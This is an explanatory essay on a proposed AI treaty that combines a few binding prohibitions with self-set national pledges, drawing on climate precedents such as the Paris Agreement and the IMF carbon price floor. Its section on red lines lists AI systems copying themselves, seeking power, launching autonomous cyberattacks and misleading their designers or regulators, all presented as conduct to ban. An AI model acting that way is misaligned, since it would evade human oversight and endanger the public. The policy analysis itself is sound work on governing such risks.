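# An AI treaty with a few binding prohibitions and self-set national pledges

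## What the two-layer design is

A two-layer AI treaty is a proposed international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Every party would accept the same short list of binding duties, called the floor, and each government would write its own commitments on everything else and submit them under the treaty as pledges. The floor would consist largely of red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that states prohibit outright rather than weigh case by case. Pledges would cover matters on which governments differ in outlook or capacity, such as how thoroughly developers must test their systems. The idea comes from climate law, where negotiators and economists spent years looking for a combination of fixed international rules and national choice that large emitters would accept.

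### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds only the states that have accepted it. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) codifies the rules on making, interpreting and ending treaties. Its preamble affirms the principle of free consent and *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that parties must keep their agreements.

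A state normally consents to a treaty in two steps. Its government first signs the text, which shows support but does not yet oblige the state to carry out the treaty. The state then ratifies the treaty, formally accepting its duties. Ratification usually requires the legislature's approval, so, according to the Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter*, it generally signals more commitment at home than a political agreement that the executive can make alone. The treaty must also enter into force, which happens once enough states have ratified it.

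The gap between these steps can be long. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed on the first day. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members, and takes effect at least three months after that. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 20 states and the European Union as signatories. Only the EU had ratified, in May (Council of Europe, 2026), and it is not a Council member, so its ratification does not count towards the three required from members. The convention therefore could not enter into force before February 2027. GPPi's *Global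 AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes it as the first binding international AI treaty, which is right about its legal form, but more than two years after the first signatures its duties still applied to nobody.

Companies build most advanced AI systems but do not become parties to treaties, so a state that has accepted a prohibition has to impose it on them through its own law. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, set out this principle for climate change in a July 2025 advisory opinion. It said that states' climate duties include regulating private actors with due diligence, and that a state may be responsible if it takes no legislative or regulatory measures to limit the emissions of companies under its jurisdiction. Nobody has to show that the company was acting for the government, because the responsibility is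 for the state's own failure to act.

An AI treaty could explicitly forbid each party from doing something itself and from allowing anyone under its jurisdiction to do it. The Council of Europe's convention is looser, letting each party choose whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or address the risks through other measures. Norway declared that it would apply them, Ukraine chose other "appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act. That choice may be tolerable for general principles. For binding prohibitions it would be a serious weakness, because a laboratory could face a strict ban in one country and a vague policy in another.

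### Duties of substance and duties of procedure

A substantive duty requires a state to do or refrain from something in the world, for example to cut emissions or not to build a weapon. A procedural duty requires it to report, submit a plan or take part in a review. Both can be fully binding. The Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, shows that a treaty can consist largely of procedural duties.

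Each party to the Paris Agreement writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). According to *Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2021), parties must prepare and communicate a plan every five years, with enough information for others to understand it. They must also maintain the plan, account for it, and pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving it. They have no duty to achieve it. A state therefore breaks the treaty if it sends no plan, but not if it promises a 40% cut, makes a serious effort and manages 25%. Lawyers and political scientists use the term "pledge and review" for arrangements like this, in which states set their own commitments and others examine them, with no penalty for weak or missed ones.

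A single verb can determine whether a provision is binding. In Article 4 of the *Paris Agreement*, each party "shall" communicate a plan, but developed countries "should" take the lead with economy-wide targets. Bodansky (2016) recounts that the final text in Paris contained "shall" in a provision negotiators had meant to be non-binding, and that they had to correct it to "should".

The International Court of Justice has since read more substance into the agreement than many governments did. It held that the duty to pursue domestic measures is a substantive duty of conduct, which means a state must make its best efforts but need not guarantee the result. It also rejected the argument that states have complete discretion over the content of their plans. Each plan must go further than the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", and all the plans together must be capable of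 meeting the temperature goal. Four years earlier, Bodansky had classed progression and ambition as normative expectations, separate from the legal obligations. The opinion is advisory and sets no figure for any one state, so the practical difference may be small. Still, it gives governments reason to ask whether a court could one day find a minimum standard in pledges they thought they could set freely. The risk is probably lower for AI, because the Court relied heavily on a shared numerical goal, 1.5°C, and AI policy has nothing comparable.

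Even on the Court's reading, the firm substantive duty in the Paris Agreement depends on targets that each state sets for itself. A floor of binding prohibitions would go further, because its drafters would have to agree on a single text stating what no party may do. A state that did any of those things would breach the treaty, whatever its own pledges said.

### An invented treaty

An imaginary text makes the parts easier to see. Its first article contains three prohibitions. No party may do any of the following, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so:

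- give an AI system the decision to launch a nuclear weapon;
- build or supply an AI system for designing biological weapons;
- release an AI system that copies itself onto other people's computers without permission.

The second article requires every party to file a national schedule within a year and to renew it every three years. The schedule has three headings (testing, transparency and incident reporting), and each government decides what to write under them. The third article requires parties to report annually on their schedules and to answer questions from other governments. Three imaginary parties might make the following commitments.

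| | Country A, home to several large developers | Country B, with few developers and many users | Country C, with a small administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | The three prohibitions | The three prohibitions | The three prohibitions |
| Pledge on testing | Outside experts test every large model before release | Regulators test AI products for hospitals | The government joins a regional testing centre within three years |
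| Pledge on transparency | Developers publish their safety plans | Ministries keep a public register of the AI they use | Ministries tell citizens when they are dealing with a machine |
| Pledge on incident reporting | Developers report serious incidents within three days | Banks and hospitals report once a year | The government opens a contact point |

Suppose that Country A knowingly lets a company release a self-copying system. This breaches the floor, and other parties can hold the country responsible under international law. In the same year, its outside experts test only half of the large models, which falls short of its pledge. The only consequence is that the government faces awkward questions at the next review. Country A also fails to submit its annual report. This breaches a procedural duty, even though the report would have contained only news of the missed pledge.

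The example assumes answers to several questions that real negotiators would fight over, including what to prohibit, what counts as a "large model" and how anyone would detect a violation.

### Two kinds of floor

The prohibitions and the pledges in the invented treaty cover different things, whereas other two-layer treaties could put both on the same scale. This difference matters when assessing what the pledges add.

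A same-scale floor sets a minimum on the same quantity that pledges can raise. The standard example is a minimum carbon price. Suppose that a treaty requires every party to charge at least $30 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, and that one country pledges $50. The pledge is $20 above the floor. To know what it adds, one also needs the baseline, which is what the country would have done with no treaty at all. If it would have charged $40 anyway, only $10 of the pledge is new. The part of a pledge that goes beyond both the floor and the baseline is its additionality:

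additionality = pledge − the higher of floor and baseline (or zero, if the result is negative)

A second country would have charged $10 without a treaty and pledges exactly $30. Its pledge has zero additionality, but the treaty has tripled its carbon price, entirely because of the floor. A treaty's depth is how far it makes its parties depart from their baselines, and here the second country has departed furthest, despite its unimpressive pledge.

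With a separate-subject floor, the prohibitions and the pledges cover different things. The invented treaty has this kind of floor, as do most proposals for AI red lines. The floor can't be subtracted from a pledge here, because no amount of incident reporting counts as "more" of a ban on automated nuclear launch. Every pledge goes beyond the floor simply by covering a different subject, so going beyond it doesn't show how much effort a government is making. The only test left is to compare the pledge with the baseline. If Country A already had a law requiring developers to publish their safety plans, its transparency pledge would go beyond the floor but add nothing.

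That test is demanding for AI because governments and companies have already made many non-binding promises on the same subjects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists among these promises the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced models and a reporting framework that followed in February 2025. The code's eleven commitments include adversarial testing and marking the origin of AI-generated content. A government could copy much of its schedule from such documents.

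An AI treaty could also set a floor on the same scale as its pledges. It might require all parties to test models above a certain size, while some pledged to test smaller ones as well. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, observe that general treaty duties tend to work this way, as a minimum with no explicit ceiling. Ambitious governments can legislate well past the minimum, though others may treat it as a ceiling.

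### Proposals for AI

Villalobos and Maas, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, have also made the most careful legal case for a mixed treaty. They start from the framework convention, a treaty in which states first accept broad duties and then specify them in later agreements, called protocols. This form suits a divided world and a fast-changing technology because states can join before they have settled the details. But it has often been slow. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement entered into force 11 and 22 years after the climate convention. The ozone protocol was an exception, following its convention by only four months. States may also ratify a convention and then decline to join the protocols that make its duties specific.

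Their remedy is a hybrid convention. Where most states already agree, it would contain specific duties, including red lines, with means of verification from the start. One candidate they mention is a ban on highly advanced systems that could plan over long periods, might be misaligned (might pursue aims their developers did not intend) or would be very easy to misuse. Everything else would begin as vague commitments, with a list of protocols that parties would have to negotiate, perhaps by set dates. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is a precedent, since it regulated the transport of waste in detail and left liability to a later protocol.

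This hybrid has one of the design's two layers, a floor of specific duties. Its vague commitments are worded the same for every party, and the parties would later make them precise together. They are not pledges, because no government has to write and submit its own.

Other proposals are modelled more directly on the Paris Agreement. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, a 2026 paper abstract on the National University of Singapore's website, starts from the view that imposing goals does not bring in more states and that leaving states completely free to set their own does not produce results. It proposes combining voluntary commitments and peer accountability with shared global goals, in a layered structure with separate arrangements for different domains. Phased implementation and technical help for developing countries would make it easier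 to join. The abstract does not name any prohibitions or give an example of a pledge.

Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, is more concrete in Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026). She wants to combine the flexibility of climate diplomacy with the discipline of nuclear control, and her proposals include mandatory incident reporting, shared evaluation standards, protection of model weights (the files that hold a trained system) and independent testing of dangerous systems. She does not say which of these would be identical for all parties and which each government would set for itself, a choice on which a two-layer treaty depends. The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more sceptical. It credits self-set targets with widening participation in climate law but notes that they also let states promise little and free-ride.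 It adds that most experts who compare the two fields recommend a scientific body for AI, not a treaty.

The nearest match is Stauffacher's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva. It proposes a narrow binding core against loss of human control and against the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The core would apply only to systems that show exceptional capabilities and took at least 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations to train, a threshold at the very top of the range. States would also cooperate voluntarily on technical matters, and would keep full discretion over everything else. The proposal is modelled on banking regulation after 2008, when governments agreed on common standards for the banks whose collapse would endanger the global system and left other banks to national rules. The core is a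 separate-subject floor, but in the remaining areas states file no schedules and nobody reviews what they do.

The most detailed drafts cover only binding prohibitions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out limits on the computing power used in training, legal prohibitions on dangerous research, and verification through the tracking of AI chips. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* introduces a treaty under which states would pause AI development once their safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. There is no comparable draft for national pledges. Neither proposal specifies both layers by providing the text of the prohibitions, a form for the pledges, and a rule for judging whether a pledge adds anything.

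The case for the design therefore has to rest on its parts and on similar treaties in other fields. The questions are whether enough states, above all the United States and China, would accept the binding prohibitions, and whether the pledges would produce anything that the prohibitions and existing national policies do not.

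## How climate proposals combined fixed rules with national choice

Climate negotiators first tried strict common rules, then almost complete national freedom, and both disappointed them. Bodansky and Diringer (2014) explained the difficulty in *Building Flexibility and Ambition into a 2015 Climate Agreement*, a year before the Paris conference. A treaty's effect depends on how strict its commitments are, how many states join, and how many comply. Strict commitments leave governments little room, so fewer join. Full flexibility attracts more, but they may promise only what they already planned to do.

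The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 took the strict approach. It allowed only one type of commitment, a binding limit on a country's total emissions, which governments negotiated together and measured by common rules. No party could opt out of a provision or change its own target. A party could escape its commitments only by leaving the treaty, as Canada did in 2011 when it faced non-compliance. To win even limited participation, negotiators had to loosen Australia's target and let former communist economies measure their targets against an earlier year, when their emissions were higher. The states willing to accept targets for a second period produced only about 14% of global emissions.

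The Copenhagen Accord (2009) and the Cancún Agreements (2010) instead let each government largely define its own commitment. More than 90 countries, which together produced more than 80% of global emissions, made numerical pledges. But the pledges together fell short of what the 2°C goal required. Governments did not have to state their baselines or accounting rules, so outsiders struggled to compare the pledges or to tell whether a country was meeting its own.

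The gap between 14% and 80% overstates how much strictness alone reduced coverage, because Kyoto set targets only for developed countries and so could never have come near 80%. The figures still show why participation matters so much. If the parties to a strict treaty produce 14% of the world's emissions and cut them 20% below their baselines, global emissions fall by 2.8%. A loose treaty covering 80% of emissions would reduce the global total by 3.2% if its parties cut just 4%, but it would achieve nothing if their pledges only repeated existing plans.

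Bodansky and Diringer saw advantages in flexibility beyond attracting members. Governments can try different policies and respond to new information, and they may promise more at the start if they know they can adjust later. The main drawback is weaker reciprocity. Governments act in large part because others have agreed to act too, and this incentive weakens when each sets its commitment alone.

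### Two kinds of hybrid and five devices

Bodansky and Diringer described two ways of mixing international rules with national discretion. One is to settle some issues internationally and leave the rest to governments. Under the Ramsar Convention on wetlands, for example, each party must list at least one wetland of international importance, but may choose which wetlands to list and how to conserve them. By May 2014 its 168 parties had listed 2,182 sites, about 13 each, so the low minimum did not stop governments from going further. The count doesn't show how many of those wetlands they would have protected anyway.

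The invented AI treaty divides the issues in the same way. Three prohibitions apply to all parties, and each party's national schedule covers the rest.

The other kind of hybrid applies an international rule to an issue but leaves governments some choice within that rule. Bodansky and Diringer listed five ways to do this.

**Alternatives** give a party more than one way to comply. The Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution sets emission limits for new industrial sources, but a party may use a different strategy if it achieves equivalent overall emissions. In the AI treaty, Country A might have to license every laboratory able to build a system for designing biological weapons. Country C, which has no such laboratories, could instead control imports of these systems and online access to them. Somebody would have to judge whether the two approaches gave equal protection, without a common unit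 like the tonnes used to measure emissions.

**Default rules** apply unless a party opts out. The Minamata Convention on mercury sets dates for phasing out certain products and lets parties register exemptions, but only when they join. An exemption lasts at most five years past the phase-out date. The AI treaty could require outside experts to test every large model before release unless a government had registered an exemption on joining. Country B could then take five years to train its testers, but it would have to request the delay publicly.

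**Opt-in provisions** bind only the states that choose them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human-rights treaty, has its procedure for individual complaints in a separate optional protocol. An optional protocol to an AI treaty could allow foreign inspectors into data centres. A few governments might accept it at first, and others might follow after seeing how inspectors treated commercial secrets.

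**Contextual standards** soften a duty with words such as "where appropriate". Under the Gothenburg Protocol, a party must use the best techniques for preventing ammonia emissions "where it considers it appropriate". The AI treaty might require governments to make developers publish their safety plans "as far as national circumstances allow". Almost any government could agree to that duty because it would be almost impossible to break.

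**Guidelines** create expectations but no legal duty. For example, the parties might agree on a form for incident reports and a common scale of severity. Country B could ignore both without making the formal objection that a default rule would require. Other governments could still criticise it for producing reports that cannot be compared with others.

These devices suit pledges better than prohibitions. The treaty's floor of binding prohibitions could allow alternatives, and perhaps a short exemption for research systems already in use. But if states had to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions only "where appropriate", no one could establish a breach. Opt-in rules and guidelines belong outside the floor because they do not bind every party.

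The international rules Bodansky and Diringer envisioned for the 2015 agreement were also mostly about procedure, such as what governments must disclose and who reviews it. The Paris Agreement followed that pattern, so it is a precedent for the pledge layer but much less help with a substantive minimum. The closest climate model for such a minimum is a proposal economists made six years later.

### A minimum carbon price under national plans

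In June 2021, three International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists proposed that large emitters agree on a minimum carbon price. Parry, Black and Roaf (2021), in *Proposal for an International Carbon Price Floor among Large Emitters*, intended it to reinforce the Paris Agreement and leave countries' own climate plans in place. The views were their own, not the IMF's, although the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, also promoted the idea to the G20 group of major economies, according to The Business Standard's *IMF chief urges G20 to adopt carbon price floor*. The average price across all the world's emissions was only $3 a tonne, because four-fifths of them carried no price, according to the IMF's *A Proposal to Scale Up Global Carbon Pricing* (2021).

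The main scenario had six participants: China, India, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada. The economists expected China, India and the United States alone to produce 57% of the world's carbon dioxide in 2030, so a small group could achieve much of the needed reduction. A minimum price would also be simpler to negotiate than emissions targets, because governments would have only one number to discuss. When they bargain over targets, a lenient target for one means a stricter target for another or a weaker result for all. A minimum price also commits governments to a policy, whereas an emissions target commits them to a result and lets them choose how to reach it.

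The minimum carbon price could vary with income. Advanced economies would charge at least $75 per tonne of emissions, China $50 and India $25. Each participant would have to meet either the minimum price or its Paris plan, whichever was stricter. The proposal therefore sets a floor on the same scale as the national plans, provided that someone can work out the carbon price each plan implies.

Parry and colleagues added several concessions to make the arrangement more acceptable:

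- A government could use a carbon tax or a system of tradable emission permits.
- One that found carbon pricing politically impossible could use other policies with the same effect on emissions, which is an alternative in Bodansky and Diringer's sense.
- The price might at first apply only to power stations and industry, where existing schemes were easiest to compare.
- Richer members might finance a fund for poorer ones. The authors' illustration was $10 billion a year, about 1% of what a $50 price would raise across the G20.

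The prototype for these proposals was Canada, where the federal government set a minimum carbon price and let provinces choose how to charge it. The federal government imposed its own scheme on any province that fell short, but no international body could do that to China or the United States.

The best-known result for the tiered floor, a cut in emissions of about 23% below baseline by 2030, assumes that governments also carry out their national plans. That cut would be just enough to enter the range for limiting warming to 2°C. The plans alone would deliver 10.9% and the combination 22.6%, so the floor adds 11.7 percentage points.

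### What the floor would add

He, Zhai and Ma (2024), in *An Analysis of the IMF's International Carbon Price Floor*, separated the two layers more carefully. Boston University funded the work, and its authors are based in Beijing and Singapore. They used a model of the world economy that tracks production and trade between countries year by year. In one set of runs, governments kept their current carbon prices, and in another they met their NDCs in full through carbon pricing. He, Zhai and Ma then added the six-party floor to each set.

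| Policies in 2030 | Cut in emissions: Parry and colleagues | Cut in emissions: He and colleagues | Cost as a share of world GDP: He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor with current policies | Not reported | 15% | 0.4% |
| NDCs fully met, no floor | 10.9% | 12% | 1.0% |
| NDCs fully met, with floor | 22.6% | 23% | 1.2% |

The floor adds 15 percentage points if governments would otherwise do no more than they do now, and 11 if they would meet their national pledges (NDCs) anyway. Once a floor is in place, the pledges add 8 points. The two layers overlap a little because some countries would have to make some of the same cuts under either one.

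The two studies agree closely on the combined effect, even though they use different models and Parry and colleagues count only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. More importantly, He and colleagues calculated that participants would need very different carbon prices to meet their NDCs by pricing alone, which affects who would have to change.

| Participant | Price implied by its NDC | Proposed floor | What the floor adds if the NDC is met |
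|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $611 | $75 | $0 |
| European Union | $417 | $75 | $0 |
| United States | $244 | $75 | $0 |
| Canada | $112 | $75 | $0 |
| China | $13 | $50 | $37 |
| India | $4 | $25 | $21 |

If countries met their NDCs, the floor would change nothing for the four richer participants. China and India would bear the entire additional burden, even though the income tiers were designed to spare them. He and colleagues estimated that the floor would reduce China's GDP by 1.1% and India's by 0.2%. They concluded that major economies were unlikely to adopt it in this form. The original proposal's annex had already listed 11 of 19 G20 countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany, whose plans were so ambitious that even a $75 floor would not affect them.

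In the study, China and India would contribute 80% of the total emissions reduction under current policies and 50% if NDCs are met. An agreement without them would therefore lose much of its effect. Boston University's *An Analysis of the IMF's International Carbon Price Floor Proposal*, which summarises the study, presents these shares as a 50 to 80% cut in global emissions.

The modelling probably overstates how unevenly the floor would affect countries. Governments also use subsidies and regulation to meet their plans, so a country on course for its NDC might still charge much less than $75. Some governments will miss their plans, and it is disputed whether the plans go beyond business as usual. The United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement, so the more relevant comparison for it is with current policies, against which the floor cuts US emissions by 22%. A floor is most useful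 where pledges are weak or governments abandon them, but those governments also have the most reason to refuse it.

The GDP figures also leave out some benefits. Parry and colleagues argued that cleaner air would make India better off even before counting any gain to the climate. Compensation is another possible answer. At the current size of the two economies, a fund of $10 billion a year might roughly cover India's loss, but only a small fraction of China's. Trade pressure looks weaker still. In modelling by He and colleagues, rich countries' charges on carbon-intensive imports cost China 0.14% of GDP under current policies, far less than the floor would.

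### What became of the proposal

No group of governments has adopted the IMF staff's price floor. Finance ministers discussed it in April 2022 at a meeting of their Coalition for Climate Action, alongside a German plan for a climate club and the EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports. The foreword to *International Coordination Mechanisms for Climate Change Mitigation* (Black, Parry and Roaf, 2023) describes the coalition as "not striving for coordinated policies" among its members. In *Climate and multilateralism* (Fontagné, Grieco and Weber, 2022), economists at the French central bank argued that the proposal did not settle how to share the effort between countries, or how to stop production from moving to places with lower carbon prices.

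The Global Climate Policy Project's *Building a Climate Coalition* (2025), a joint Harvard and MIT proposal, would apply a carbon price floor only to steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. Members would charge either $50 everywhere or $25, $50 or $75 depending on national income, and would impose a matching charge on imports from non-members. In the proposal's modelling, this cuts emissions about seven times more than current policies do. The coalition would include China and India but not the United States, according to E&E News' *International carbon taxes would expand under climate proposal*.

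In May 2026, the EU, Brazil and China launched the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, which sets no minimum carbon price. Seventeen countries and the EU had endorsed the idea at the previous year's climate conference, but the United States and India were not among them. According to ICAP's *EU, Brazil, and China formally launch Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets* (2026), the coalition's technical work covers monitoring, carbon accounting and the possible use of carbon credits. The Global Climate Policy Project's *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice* (2026) models what would happen if the endorsing countries adopted a minimum price, and notes that they have not committed to one.

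International shipping offers a more direct test, because governments there have negotiated over a binding charge. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, agreed in principle on rules that would make large ships pay if their fuel exceeded set emission limits. That October, the United States and Saudi Arabia led a successful effort to postpone adoption. According to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), governments deferred the decision again on 4 December 2026, even though most of them supported the core design.

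The latest UN shipping talks produced a weaker climate text, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* reported that if governments choose a weaker alternative, they will have to approve it in April 2027 and adopt it in October. An observer from a German conservation group, quoted in Rhein-Zeitung's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026), counted Argentina, Panama and Liberia among the opponents of stricter rules. Panama and Liberia's opposition matters because many ships sail under their flags.

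The US objects to more than the details of the shipping rules. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "there will be no global taxes" while he is president, as Hindustan Times' *Trump boasted of stopping an 'obscure' UN agency's 'carbon tax'* reported. His administration would almost certainly reject a general carbon price floor too.

National carbon pricing has spread in the meantime. India and Japan are among the countries with new schemes, and direct carbon prices now cover nearly 30% of global emissions, according to World Bank figures in Twidale (2026), *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025*. The average price on covered emissions has doubled in ten years to nearly $21 a tonne. Across all emissions, including those with no price, the average is roughly $6, still well below the $25 proposed for India. Governments have moved in the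 direction the IMF economists wanted, but without agreeing on a minimum price.

### What carries over to AI

The price floor was comparatively easy to design because everything in it could be measured on one scale. It could have three levels for three income groups. Where the floor and a national plan differed, the stricter one could apply, and a state could use a regulation instead of a tax if it saved as many tonnes. Most AI red lines would form a separate-subject floor, which allows none of this. A state either keeps AI out of the decision to launch a nuclear weapon or it does not, so that ban cannot sensibly be weaker for poorer states.

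An AI treaty could also give poorer countries more time to meet some obligations. The Global Climate Policy Project suggests that a carbon coalition might do this by setting one minimum carbon price and giving lower-income members longer to reach it. Extra time would work for AI reporting duties, which require trained staff. Delaying a prohibition would be dangerous, because a company could move to a country where the ban did not yet apply, and a self-copying system released there could spread worldwide. It would be safer to apply the ban to all members at once and pay for poorer countries to enforce it.

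A minimum standard measured on a common scale remains possible for AI duties that involve quantities, such as the share of models that outside experts test or the days allowed for reporting an incident. Experience with climate policy suggests that governments would still argue over how to compare their efforts, even with a shared unit. The official carbon prices for steel in the EU and China differ by $75 a tonne, but the Global Climate Policy Project found that the gap shrinks to about $35 after allowing for free permits and other features. Black and colleagues warned that it would be even harder to agree on the price equivalent of a regulation. The problem is worse for AI, because two governments could both promise to test every large model and one could run a much less thorough test.

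A floor of AI prohibitions would also affect different countries from a carbon price floor, which requires the most change from large emitters with low carbon prices. The prohibitions would mainly constrain states whose companies or armed forces are close to violating them, above all the United States and China. Most other governments could accept them without changing much, so the number of ratifications would be a poor measure of the treaty's reach. Climate analysts judged Kyoto by the share of emissions its parties produced, and the equivalent for AI would be the share of advanced AI development that takes place in states that accept the prohibitions.

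The failure to adopt a carbon price floor is only weak evidence that governments would reject binding prohibitions in an AI treaty. A carbon price raises costs across an economy every year, whereas a ban on something that no one is doing yet places little burden on governments when they accept it. But such a ban may also change little. It adds depth to a treaty only if at least one party would otherwise have done what it prohibits.

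## Choosing and writing the prohibitions

Scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed dozens of AI red lines, usually as a heading or a single sentence. Treaty drafters have to be more exact and decide whose conduct to restrict, at what stage and with which exceptions. Those choices largely determine which governments will accept the ban and whether it has any effect.

### Where the candidates come from

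Campaigners launched the best-known appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories, who now include more than 300 prominent figures, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December. The call contains no specific prohibitions. Its organisers, The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety, separately list ten examples, from automated nuclear launch to AI systems that pose as humans. The organisers endorse none of these examples because they want scientists and diplomats to settle the wording together.

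The organisers report that six workshops in five countries independently produced the same six areas of concern: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. The campaign convened the workshops itself, which weakens this result as evidence of international agreement. Mass surveillance is among the ten examples but not the six areas, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also points out.

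An earlier list came from a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of talks between leading scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award for computing, attended, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines. No AI system should:

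- copy or improve itself without human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious losses;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act already prohibits several practices, including subliminal manipulation, social scoring and some uses of real-time biometric identification. On 2 December 2026 a further ban began to apply, covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or "nudify" people (produce intimate images of them without consent). The European Commission had not proposed this ban. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a commentary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the governments of the member states introduced it in March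 2026, and the European Parliament added a similar one at the same time.

### Bans on uses, behaviour and development

The candidates restrict AI at three different stages.

| Kind of ban | What it restricts | Examples | When authorities mainly act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | What people and organisations do with AI | Automated nuclear launch, social scoring, mass surveillance | After a breach |
| System behaviour | What a system does, whatever its user asks for | Self-replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks | Before release, and after a breach |
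| Development above a threshold | Which systems anyone may train | Superintelligence, or any training run above a computing limit | Before training |

The timing for uses and behaviour follows the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by members of one of its expert councils. They argue that the law can usually punish people after they misuse a system, as it does with other human conduct, but that dangerous behaviour by the system itself may call for design rules in advance.

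Drafters can often address the same danger with any of the three kinds of prohibition. To keep AI from helping people make biological weapons, a treaty could forbid using it for that purpose, releasing systems that give such help, or training systems powerful enough to give it. A ban on use leaves researchers the most freedom but may be enforced only after an attack. A ban on training prevents the most harm but also blocks systems that would have been harmless.

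A single article can also combine two kinds of prohibition. The EU's nudification ban covers systems sold for that purpose, systems sold without reasonable safety measures, and the people or organisations that deploy them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A company therefore can't avoid the ban by calling its product a general image editor.

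### Four tests

Drafters can narrow the list of prohibitions by asking four questions. Can they define the forbidden act? Could other governments detect a breach? What would the states that matter most, above all the United States and China, have to give up? Would the ban forbid anything that states do not already forbid or avoid?

A good definition can leave some cases to be settled later. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. EU legislators did something like this when they specified that altering an image is not "manipulation" if it exposes no more of the body and does not change the nature of any sexual activity shown. Power-seeking is much harder to define. The post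 tentatively defines it as an action that gives an AI system a substantially greater ability to achieve goals in future, which might include renting a faster server to finish a user's work.

The World Economic Forum's experts propose that a red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. Clarity corresponds to the definition test. Obvious unacceptability is harder to use in a treaty, because the worse an act looks, the more likely governments are to forbid or avoid it already. The experts partly address this by adding that compliance should require substantial work from developers, well beyond a simple filter on a system's answers.

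The bans that are easiest for states to accept tend to add little, since they forbid what nobody wanted to do. Such a ban can still be worth having if it comes early, before armed forces or companies have built their plans around what it forbids.

Four candidates show how differently the tests can turn out.

| Candidate | Definition | Detection | Cost to the US and China | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
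| Leaving nuclear launch decisions to AI | Easy for the final order, hard for systems that advise | Very hard, since command systems are secret | Low | Low for these two, higher for other nuclear states |
| AI help with biological weapons | Hard, because the same knowledge serves medicine | Possible for models that outsiders can test, hard for secret programmes | Moderate, since it limits which models companies can release | Moderate: the weapons are already illegal, but few developers have a legal duty to prevent such help |
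| Uncontrolled self-replication | Fairly easy for copying, hard for self-improvement | Possible once copies spread, harder inside a laboratory | Low for copying, high for self-improvement | Fairly high |
| Mass surveillance or social scoring | Hard, especially the exceptions for policing | Possible for open schemes, hard for secret ones | High | High in binding form |

The nuclear ban would require the fewest concessions of the four prohibitions. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A treaty would make that political statement binding and could extend it to other nuclear powers. It would probably change little in how either country runs its forces today. It might also fail to prevent the likelier danger, that a human gives the order but has hardly any chance to judge it. For example, an AI system might detect an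 apparent attack, recommend one response and leave a president two minutes to decide. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which reports on a discussion among 76 experts in London in December 2025, includes a similar warning about military AI in general, that outsiders will always struggle to tell whether a human is making a decision or merely rubber-stamping it.

For biological weapons, it is hard to define what counts as help. The World Economic Forum's experts point out that it depends on what the user intends and already knows. Testing a model's biological knowledge is not enough, since a model can answer exam questions without enabling a beginner to make a weapon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses a more convincing test, a randomised trial comparing what non-experts can achieve with and without the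 model. The trial would be slow and would need careful limits, but it would give negotiators a way to measure how much the model helps.

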